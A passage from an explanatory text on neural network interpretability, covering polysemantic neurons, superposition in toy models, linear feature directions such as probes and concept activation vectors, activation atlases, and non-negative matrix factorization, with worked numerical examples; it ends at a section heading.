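The simplest remedy is to show examples from the whole range of activations. If cats activated neuron 55 a little more strongly than cars, the ten photographs that activate it most might contain no cars, but a sample of moderate activations would include some. Such a sample can also confirm that a unit has one meaning. The photographs that strongly activate GoogLeNet's curve detectors show curves at the expected angle, and Olah and colleagues report that those that moderately activate them show less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. For a unit like the "intensifying adjectives" feature, a sample across the range would quickly show that the label is inadequate.

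A display can also show several pictures of one unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune warn that a single picture of a multifaceted neuron tends to mix colors, scales and parts of objects that don't belong together. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes several pictures at once and subtracts a penalty from the score when they are similar. The penalty is the cosine similarity between summaries of the pictures, which record how strongly pairs of channels respond together. For neuron 55, this produces pictures of cats, foxes and cars. However, the penalty can introduce irrelevant details such as eyes, and for the ball neuron it did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. A viewer should therefore check the pictures against real photographs before using them to count the things the unit responds to.

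For language models, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each unit several labels. Their method has three steps:

1. sample 1,000 text excerpts whose average activation falls in the unit's top 1 percent;
2. convert the excerpts into vectors with a separate language model and sort them into five clusters;
3. have a large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, describe what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.

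A polysemanticity score then measures how similar the five labels are. Lower similarity indicates a more polysemantic unit. An earlier OpenAI project had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues generated text to match each one and calculated how often it activated the unit more than control text did. A useless label should score about 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of a unit's five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.65 when they shuffled labels among units and 0.68 when they built the clusters from random sentences. The shuffled labels scored above 0.5 because picking the best of five tends to raise the score even when the labels are useless. Averaged over all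 five labels, the scores were 0.65 for PRISM and 0.52 for shuffled labels, so PRISM's labels carry information about their units, but a typical one predicts activation only weakly.

PRISM can also mistake other patterns for polysemanticity. It always returns five labels, and it clusters excerpts by topic, which may have little to do with why the unit is active. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" could receive one label about finance and another about rivers, and so look polysemantic. PRISM also samples only the top 1 percent, so it misses whatever the unit does when it is less active. Several labels are still better than a single false one, as long as viewers treat them as candidates to check.

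All these displays keep the neuron as the unit and show more accurately that it responds to one thing or another. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead suggests rotating the dictionary, so that the viewer sees combinations of neurons with cleaner meanings. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars and another only to cars, with activations of (3, 0) on a cat and (3, 3) on a car. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the car, so this combination responds only to cats. The subtraction works because the second neuron distinguishes cars from cats. Finding the right combination is much harder if every neuron in the layer responds to several things.

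## Superposition: more features than neurons

The subtraction that separated cats from cars worked because the layer had two neurons for two features. With three independent features and two neurons, adding and subtracting activations cannot isolate every feature from the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which results in polysemantic neurons.

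The hypothesis treats an activation vector as a sum of features:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ = Σ aⱼfⱼ

Each fⱼ is a direction of length 1, aⱼ is the strength of feature j on the current input, and n is larger than the number of dimensions d. At most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. However, the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d, a result from geometry noted in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer with thousands of neurons can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons if the features' directions can overlap slightly.

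### Interference

Taking the dot product of the activation with one feature's direction gives

fᵢ · x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature j

The first term is the strength a viewer wants to know. The second is interference from the other active features, which add to or subtract from the total because their directions overlap with fᵢ.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and five features, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon:

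f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.31, 0.95), f₃ = (−0.81, 0.59), f₄ = (−0.81, −0.59), f₅ = (0.31, −0.95)

The first neuron responds to feature 1 at 1 and to features 2 and 5 at 0.31, and goes negative for the other two. A viewer would find one strong meaning and two weaker ones. Reading along the feature directions gives the following:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
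|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 2 and 5 at strength 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes the interference in the first row, leaving 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. In the second row, the same procedure leaves a nonzero reading only for feature 1, which is not active.

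When features 2 and 5 are both active at strength 1, their second coordinates cancel and the activation is (0.62, 0). Feature 1 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same activation, so no procedure can tell the two cases apart from these numbers. Choosing the explanation with the fewest features gives feature 1, which is wrong. Penalizing total strength leads to the same mistake, since 0.62 is less than 2. Later layers receive the same two numbers, so they can't distinguish the cases from this activation either. A display that showed feature 1 would therefore misdescribe the input, though it would accurately describe the activation the next layer receives.

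Interference also affects the connections between units. A later neuron that reads feature 1 by its direction also has a connection of 0.31 from each of features 2 and 5, whether or not this is useful to the network. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers such connections a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general, rather than why it gave one particular output.

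### Small networks with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. The Anthropic team behind *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Each input was a list of feature strengths, a. Each strength was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

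x = Wa

a′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, which can have any length here, so the first line is the sum from the hypothesis. To estimate each feature, the second line takes a dot product, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Training minimized the squared difference between a and a′, giving more weight to more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, at any level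 of sparsity.

Two features sharing one dimension show why sparsity and ReLU both matter. Suppose the first feature has direction 1 and the second has direction −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the stored number is 0.8 and the readings for the two features are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, so both values are correct. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and both readings are zero. When each feature is active independently on 10 percent of inputs, both are active on only 1 percent, whereas dropping the second feature would cause an error on 10 percent. If both are always active, they always interfere, so sharing the dimension doesn't help.

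The team found that networks switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition. They also found that networks can compute with features in superposition. In one experiment, 40 hidden neurons had to produce the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it could handle only 20 features. When the features were often active, each neuron served one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several, and when each feature was active on 0.1 percent of inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

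Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. A display of only the strongest examples would not show the features with small weights.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that superposition occurs in networks of this kind. It is much less certain which results also hold in large networks. The Anthropic team expected superposition to occur there too, but was far less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes.

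### Polysemanticity without superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. But a layer can have such mixed neurons without having more features than neurons. The tiny network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees has two mixed neurons and only two features. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this kind of mixing trivial because it leaves the geometry unchanged.

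Chance in training could also produce mixed neurons. Even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, the random starting weights may connect two features strongly to the same neuron, and training may leave them there if the arrangement works well enough. A comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition* describes changes to the starting weights and training method that made small networks monosemantic, in some cases apparently without hurting performance. In those cases, a shortage of neurons can't have forced the features together.

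Counting polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't measure superposition. The difference between a rotated layer and a layer in superposition matters to a designer because a rotation is enough to fix the first, while the second needs a display with more units than neurons.

### Composition

Superposition is also easy to confuse with composition, in which a few independent features combine to describe many things. Olah explains the difference with an example from neuroscience, in which sixteen objects are made from four shapes in four colors and each neuron is either on or off.

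- One neuron per object takes 16 neurons.
- One neuron per shape and one per color takes eight. A red circle activates "red" and "circle".
- A binary code takes four, since four neurons have 16 on-off patterns.

The second code can represent more objects than it has neurons, but it isn't in superposition, because it has eight features and eight neurons. A viewer can label every neuron correctly, and one who knows "red" and "circle" from other objects can read the code for a red circle without ever having seen one. In the binary code, each neuron is on for half of the objects, and in general the next layer can't pick out a color or a shape by adding up the neurons' activations.

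Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination use all 16, and so do 16 objects that never occur together. A network can mix the two strategies when features combine only occasionally, because the patterns for rare combinations can represent other features. Sparse features seldom occur together, which is why sparsity allowed superposition in the toy networks.

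### The argument for displaying learned features

Superposition is the main reason for replacing neurons with features that a second network has learned. The argument has four premises:

1. A layer represents more features than it has neurons.
2. Each feature is a direction.
3. Only a few features are active on any one input.
4. A learning method can find the directions.

If all four premises are true, a display of neurons shows mixtures of features, and a display of the learned directions shows what the network represents. The first three premises are about the network, and Barez and colleagues still listed superposition and linear representation as hypotheses in 2026. The fourth is about sparse autoencoders and needs its own evidence.

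The argument from superposition can show that learned features represent the network more faithfully than neurons do, but not that they are easier to understand, because its premises do not address human understanding. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that a dictionary can have many entries, nearly perpendicular vectors and few active features without matching any concept that a person would recognize. They regard these conditions as necessary at most.

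### Counting features

The Anthropic team accepts the first premise mainly because there is so much to represent. Large language models store facts about little-known people, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons. The colored shapes show a weakness in this reasoning. A model could identify a person by combining features for a profession, a country and a century, just as eight neurons identify 16 objects. It may therefore be able to distinguish far more things than it has features.

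*Toy Models of Superposition* also reports that the share of polysemantic neurons in GoogLeNet rises with depth. This fits the superposition hypothesis, because deeper layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and the toy networks mixed rare features more. However, features in deeper layers could also be less aligned with individual neurons for other reasons.

Counting features directly would require a definition of a feature. The team prefers to define one as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular. The size of a learned dictionary can't replace a direct count, because researchers choose that size.

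The number of features a layer can hold is also limited because adding features increases the number active at once, even though there are exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. If each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, the team's analysis implies that the number a layer can store and recover is at most proportional to d/(p ln(1/p)). Setting the unknown constant to 1 gives about four features per dimension when p is 10 percent and about 145 when p is 0.1 percent. A large surplus is therefore possible only if most features are rare. This evidence makes the first premise plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by counting features.

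### Features with more than one dimension

The second premise is likely to hold because a layer begins by multiplying its input by weights, which lets it read a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. More complicated encodings would take extra layers to decode.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether representations are additive. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both, and found that the sum of the first two activation vectors approximated the third. The effect was statistically significant over ten sets of images, and adding the raw pixels did not produce it. This supports writing an activation as a sum, but it provides little evidence about whether each term is a single direction. Klindt and colleagues also use "superposition" for the addition itself, which can happen even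 when there are fewer features than dimensions.

A network trained on the board game Othello provided a riskier test. Researchers had recovered the board state from the network's activations, but only with a nonlinear classifier. Reading along single directions failed to show whether a square was black or white. Olah predicted that the network might still use directions, but for different features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then found that it did, as he explains in a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*. The directions recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Changing the activation along them led the network to play moves that were legal on the altered board. The result is impressive because the evidence at the time pointed the other way. It also shows how hard the second premise is to refute, since a failure to find directions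 can always mean that the researcher looked for the wrong features.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the clearest exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might count as two features, because each can vary independently. A position on a circle does not split this way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

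To find features that span more than one dimension, researchers grouped the entries of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their vectors and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with the one for the other day. GPT-2 also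 has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly. Finding a circle in a model therefore does not prove that the model can calculate with it.

A display of one direction can't show a circle. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle and the direction points at Monday, the readings from Monday to Sunday are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62, so Tuesday and Sunday look the same. Another direction could give every day a different value, but it couldn't keep all seven days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday, because a line has two ends.

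A dictionary would probably represent the circle by many features pointing to different places on it, for example one for each day. Each could have an accurate label, but someone shown seven separate units would not see that adding two days means moving two places around the circle. Positions between the days would also be hard to recognize. For example, in Mistral 7B, "very early" on a day lies closer to the previous day on the circle, and "very late" lies closer to the next.

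Engels and colleagues keep the sparse sum but allow each term to have several dimensions. They found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. The second premise therefore seems to be a good approximation for many features and false for some, but the proportions are unknown.

### How few features must be active

The third premise, that features are sparse, is supported mainly by how rarely many things appear in the world. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Some properties are much more common. White noise contains every spatial frequency at once, so a visual system that has to represent it can't rely on sparsity. Learned dictionaries provide little independent support for the premise, because their training rewards sparsity.

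How many features can be active at once without ambiguity depends on their directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with three colors in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart. Dark red, with red at ⅓ and no green or blue, has the same activation as salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue at ⅔. If no more than two colors can be active, salmon cannot occur and each activation has only one reading. In the pentagon, where the directions are closer together, even two active features can make the reading ambiguous.

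For larger layers, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active at once before a dot product, a constant and ReLU can no longer identify them correctly. For n features with well-spread directions in d dimensions, that number is of order d/log n if the active features are random, and of order √d if the method has to work for every combination. For a million features in GPT2-medium's 1,024-dimensional residual stream, these formulas give about 74 and 32. These are only rough figures because the formulas omit constant factors.

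The proofs also assume that every feature is either fully on or off. In the pentagon, feature 1 would then always produce (1, 0) when on, so (0.62, 0) could not be mistaken for it. Real features seem to vary in strength, which makes such confusions possible.

Features that tend to occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes, are the most likely to interfere with each other. The toy networks reduced this interference by representing correlated features at right angles where possible. When there was no room for both features in a correlated pair, the network sometimes stored only their combination, (a + b)/√2. A display with a single unit for the pair would then be accurate, because the network no longer represents the two features separately.

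## Directions in activation space

If a layer has more features than neurons, many of its features lie along directions that don't align with any single neuron. Finding all of these features is hard, but someone who already knows which one to look for can sometimes find it easily by collecting examples of it.

A direction shown in an explanation is a vector v, usually scaled to length 1, with a label. Its strength is the dot product v · x, where x is the activation vector. The direction's meaning depends on how v was chosen.

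### Directions from labeled examples

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for stripes. The simplest method is to average the activations for photographs with stripes, do the same for photographs without them, and subtract:

v = μ(stripes) − μ(no stripes)

The result is the difference of means. The researcher could instead train a linear probe, a classifier that labels an activation x "stripes" when w · x + b is above zero, and use its weights w as the direction. According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

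The two methods can give different directions even on perfect data. In a layer with two neurons, stripes might add 1 to the first neuron, while the photograph's brightness, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often, adds the same amount to both. The activations are then (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) without stripes, and (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3) with them. The averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0), exactly what stripes add. But this direction detects stripes poorly, because projections onto it range from 0 to 3 without stripes and from 1 to 4 with them. A probe that separates the groups by the widest possible margin has the direction (1, −1)/√2. It classifies every photograph correctly because subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels brightness.

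The second neuron never responds to stripes, but it has a large negative weight in the probe. A viewer who took the weights as a description of the concept would wrongly conclude that stripes suppress that neuron. The probe's weights are a good rule for detecting stripes, but the difference of means is the vector that stripes add to the activations.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that uses directions of this kind to explain image classifiers. The user collects images of a concept, as few as 30 in some experiments, and some random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The classifier's direction is called a concept activation vector, or CAV.

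The next step, called TCAV (testing with CAVs), estimates whether the concept matters to a class such as "zebra". Let h(x) be the network's score for the class, computed from the layer's activation x. The sensitivity to the concept is

S = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's activation increases. S is therefore the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a minute effect on every zebra would give a perfect 1. In the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, red came out as important for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

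A random set of images also produces a CAV. Layer mixed4d of GoogLeNet, for example, has 103,488 activations per image, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always separate 30 images from 30 others, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV against different random images, typically 500 times, and discard it unless the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removes meaningless vectors, but it does not remove a vector that consistently picks up something other than the intended concept.

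The two-neuron layer shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for a class of dark scenes is 5 minus the second neuron's activation. Stripes never change that activation, so the network doesn't use them for this class. The probe's direction predicts stripes perfectly, but moving along it lowers the second neuron's activation and so raises the score. S is therefore 0.71 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1 however often the probe is retrained. Using the difference of means as the direction would correctly give S = 0, but only because striped and plain photographs are equally bright in this example.

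Real networks also contain information they don't use, so a probe alone shows only that information is available. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behavior.

### Different labels on nearly the same direction

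Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested CAVs on artificial images of colored, textured shapes, where they controlled which properties occurred together. They compared CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs became slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for one concept. Displaying "red" and "triangle" as two findings about the network in this last case would count one direction twice.

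Even the mild overlap affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", the network that had seen red only on triangles got a high score for red, although color is irrelevant to the class. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably did not rely on red. But this accuracy is weak evidence, because red appears only on triangles in that dataset. A network could use red as extra evidence without making a mistake, and the TCAV score does not show whether this one did.

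CAVs for colors that exclude each other often pointed partly in opposite directions, so the vector labeled "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

The influence of a CAV on a class can also change from layer to layer. For the class "solid red squares", the CAV for "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes detected the shapes with over 93 percent accuracy in every layer. The layers rarely split evenly, but at least a quarter of those with significant scores disagreed with the rest for 23 percent of concept-class combinations in the artificial data and 14 percent in a network trained on photographs.

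### How many channels a concept needs

A direction can put weight on every neuron in a layer, but it may work nearly as well with a few. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured this in AlexNet with the marked images from Network Dissection. For each concept they learned one weight per channel, once for the task of marking the concept's pixels and once for deciding whether the concept was anywhere in the image. They then kept only the channels with the largest weights, retrained on those, and looked for the number beyond which more channels stopped helping. The last convolutional layer, with 256 channels, gave these results:

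| Task | Concepts | Channels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | Materials and parts | 8 |
| Marking pixels | Objects | 16 |
| Marking pixels | Colors | 128 |
| Recognizing the image | Scenes | about 15 |
| Recognizing the image | Most other categories | up to 50 |

In this layer, a learned combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 76 percent of concepts when marking pixels and for 88 percent when recognizing images. Most of the exceptions had few training images or covered very small areas. Networks trained without human labels gained more from combining channels than networks trained with them, which suggests that they spread these concepts over more channels.

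The study is good evidence against looking for one channel per concept. It does not show that AlexNet divides "dog" among 16 channels, because the counts depend on the task and some channels may stand for broader concepts that the classifier combines. Channel 66, for instance, seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Performance on materials and parts even fell when more channels were available, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training.

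The directions also depended on the task. The nearest neighbors of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the task was to mark pixels, but "muzzle" and "paw" when it was to recognize the image. Both directions are reasonable for "dog", and neither is the network's only one. A direction fitted to labeled examples depends on the question a viewer chose to ask, so finding one does not by itself show that the network represents the concept. For example, Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and pinstripes ranked highest. The most likely explanation is that the CEO pictures contained suits and ties, which does not require the network to have a concept of a CEO.

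Later researchers have questioned whether one vector is enough to represent a concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) derives both local and generalized concept vectors, and compares them with Net2Vec's single global vector and a version of that vector restricted to 16 channels.

### Principal components and activation atlases

Principal component analysis needs no labels. The first component is the direction of length 1 along which the activations vary most:

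v₁ = the v that maximizes Var(v · x), with |v| = 1

Each further component is the direction that captures the most remaining variance while at right angles to the earlier ones. A layer with d neurons has d components, which together reconstruct every activation exactly. The method dates from the early twentieth century. Barez and colleagues mention an early use on neural networks, a 1991 study that followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. For AlexNet, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* reports that principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons do.

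Principal components describe how activations vary, and they need not correspond to concepts. In the stripes example, the first component is (0.74, 0.67) and accounts for 96 percent of the variance, but it mostly measures brightness. Keeping only this component would lose most of the information about stripes. Superposition causes a more basic problem, because overlapping features can't all be at right angles to each other, as principal components are. If the five features of the pentagon are independent and equally variable, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so the choice of first component is arbitrary.

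*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* takes its directions from typical activations. Its authors:

1. ran one million photographs through GoogLeNet and kept the activation vector at one random position in each;
2. used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other, to lay them out on a plane;
3. drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell;
4. made a picture for each average v by optimizing an image whose activation h scored highly on (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ.

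The formula multiplies the dot product by the nth power of the cosine similarity, so matching the direction of v counts more than magnitude. Each cell is also labeled with the class that its average most supports.

The atlas led to testable predictions. One cell seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with the teeth and pink mouth of a shark, and adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale did change the network's answer to "great white shark". Ten such inserts, each tried on 1,000 photographs, produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time. The inserts were chosen by hand, and "Activation Atlas" warns that many comparisons between classes reveal nothing similar. Still, few displays of units have passed any such test.

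The atlas shows what commonly happens in a layer. It leaves out whatever the sampled photographs don't contain, and a coarse grid can average away distinctions. It also doesn't show how activations are composed, since a cell for a dog on grass does not separate the dog from the grass. The map is a flattened projection, and nobody knows whether a path across it that looks meaningful, such as one where a single fruit gradually becomes many, is a straight line in activation space.

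### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

Researchers can search for the directions that are easiest to explain, rather than choosing a direction and then explaining it. OpenAI tried this in a project best known for labeling neurons in GPT-2 XL (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a model predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

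Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe how the search adapted this procedure. It started from a random direction v and alternated between two steps:

1. Explain v as if it were a neuron, and predict its activations s(x) from the explanation.
2. Hold the predictions fixed and adjust v to increase the correlation between v · x and s(x).

In layer 10, the directions found by the search had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Both averages come from text that mixed the most activating passages with random ones. The directions were easier to explain than about 98.5 percent of the neurons from the original method.

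The experiment shows that a layer whose neurons are mostly hard to explain can contain directions that are much easier to explain, but it does not show that the network uses those directions. The second step fits a direction to a list of target values, as a probe does, except that GPT-4 supplies the targets and so determines what the search looks for. Comparing the resulting directions with neurons is also a little unfair, because the search tuned the directions, but not the neurons, to raise the score used to compare them.

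The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a direction along which activations barely change can score as well as one that accounts for most of the variation in the layer. The score doesn't measure a direction's effect on the model's output, and a unit with a high score may still be uninformative. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the project, reports that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

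Researchers have since turned to methods that learn many directions together. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reported that, by a similar score, learned dictionary features in an MLP layer outperformed both neurons and random directions. A newer method, ROTATE, searches for directions without running the model. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) project a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary, which gives each token a number. They observe that for neurons with one coherent meaning, these numbers have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens have values far from the rest, and they rotate the weights to find directions with this property. This criterion uses the model's own weights instead of GPT-4's explanations, but it also favors a particular kind of direction and could miss a feature with no clear link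 to specific tokens.

### What to show beside the name

The label on a supervised direction should be shown with the positive and negative examples used to train it. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for a network that recognizes melanoma. When the negatives were random skin images, classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where 50 percent is guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. A viewer who sees only the label "irregular streaks" can't tell whether the comparison was with no streaks or with skin images in general. The display should also include accuracy on new images and a plot of the size of the CAV's entries at each position, because training images with stripes only on the left produce a CAV for "stripes on the left".

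The examples that activate a direction most strongly are not enough to support a label, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions in BERT usually had top sentences with a common pattern. Fong and Vedaldi give another reason to show examples from across the range. They sampled photographs at every tenth of the range of performance and found that the best single channel for a concept such as "dog" often marked nothing useful outside the top tenths, while the learned combination of channels usually still marked something useful there.

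The same display for a control direction shows how much coherence to expect by chance. For a CAV, a good control is a vector trained in the same way on random images, because it could overfit in the same way. The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* measured how much the model's predictions changed when activations were moved along various directions. The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders had seemed to have an abnormally large effect, but they did not when compared with a better baseline.

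Finally, a display can let the viewer push an activation along the direction and compare the effect on the output with that of an equally large push along the control. The display needs to show which vector it used, because in the stripes example the probe's direction changed the class score and the difference of means did not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a change, by an amount that varies with the input, so a direction can matter even if pushing along it seems to have little effect.

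## Groups found by matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) finds groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of these groups, with no negative weights. Principal component analysis also learns many directions together, but its components can have negative strengths, so a viewer may have to add one component and subtract another to see what an activation contains.

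### How the factorization works

NMF needs activations that are never negative, such as those of a layer with ReLU. The procedure is:

1. Stack the activation vectors in a matrix A, with one row per input and one column per neuron.
2. Choose the number of groups, k.
3. Fill two smaller matrices with random non-negative numbers. Z has a row for each input and a column for each group. D has a row for each neuron and a column for each group.
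4. Hold D fixed and adjust Z so that ZDᵀ comes closer to A, without letting any entry fall below zero. Then hold Z fixed and adjust D in the same way.
5. Repeat step 4 until the total squared difference between A and ZDᵀ stops falling.

Each column of D is a factorized group, and each row of Z gives the groups' strengths on one input. A group with weights (1, 0, 2) and a strength of 3 contributes 3 to the first neuron and 6 to the third.

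No group can cancel what another group adds. If a group combined neurons for floppy ears and wheels, using it for a photograph of a dog would also add activation to the wheel neuron, and no other group could subtract it. The best fit therefore tends to use groups of neurons that activate together. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, trace the method's popularity to a 1999 experiment by Lee and Seung, who applied it to the pixels of face photographs and got groups that looked like noses, ears and eyes. Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 13,232 photographs and 49 groups, and also found parts of faces.

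### Several exact answers

Suppose that a layer has one neuron for ears and one for snouts, and that three photographs produce the activations (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Two different pairs of groups rebuild these activations exactly:

| Activation | Strengths of (1, 1) and (0, 1) | Strengths of (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |

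A viewer shown the first pair would report a whole face in two photographs and a lone snout in the third. The second pair is just the two neurons, and a viewer shown it would report ears in two photographs and snouts in all three. Infinitely many pairs lie between these two, because (1, t) and (0, 1) also work for any t from 0 to 1. All of them have zero reconstruction error, so the error can't be used to choose among them.

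The single neurons are always an exact answer when there are as many groups as neurons. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) gives an example with a four-column matrix, which equals itself multiplied by the identity matrix. Using fewer groups than neurons usually rules this answer out, but others can remain. As Fu and colleagues explain, any invertible matrix Q turns one factorization into another with the same product:

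ZDᵀ = (ZQ)(Q⁻¹Dᵀ)

Requiring non-negative entries excludes many choices of Q, though often not all of them.

A further assumption can determine which pair of groups is chosen. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) names two main ones, separability and minimum volume. Separability can mean that every group appears alone in at least one input. Only the first pair in the table satisfies this, since no photograph activates the ear neuron by itself. It can also mean that every group has a neuron belonging to no other group, which is true only of the pair of single neurons. Minimum volume selects groups that lie as close together as the data allow, which again gives (1, 1) and (0, 1). The groups the viewer sees therefore depend on the assumption, and the three photographs can't show which assumption is right.

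No extra assumption is needed if both Z and D satisfy a looser version of separability, but *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes this as unlikely in practice. Finding the best factorization is also NP-hard, so no known fast method always succeeds, and the alternating steps only reach a local minimum, as Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) note in *CRAFT*. Different random starting values can therefore produce different groups, even when there is a single best factorization.

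### Groups for one image

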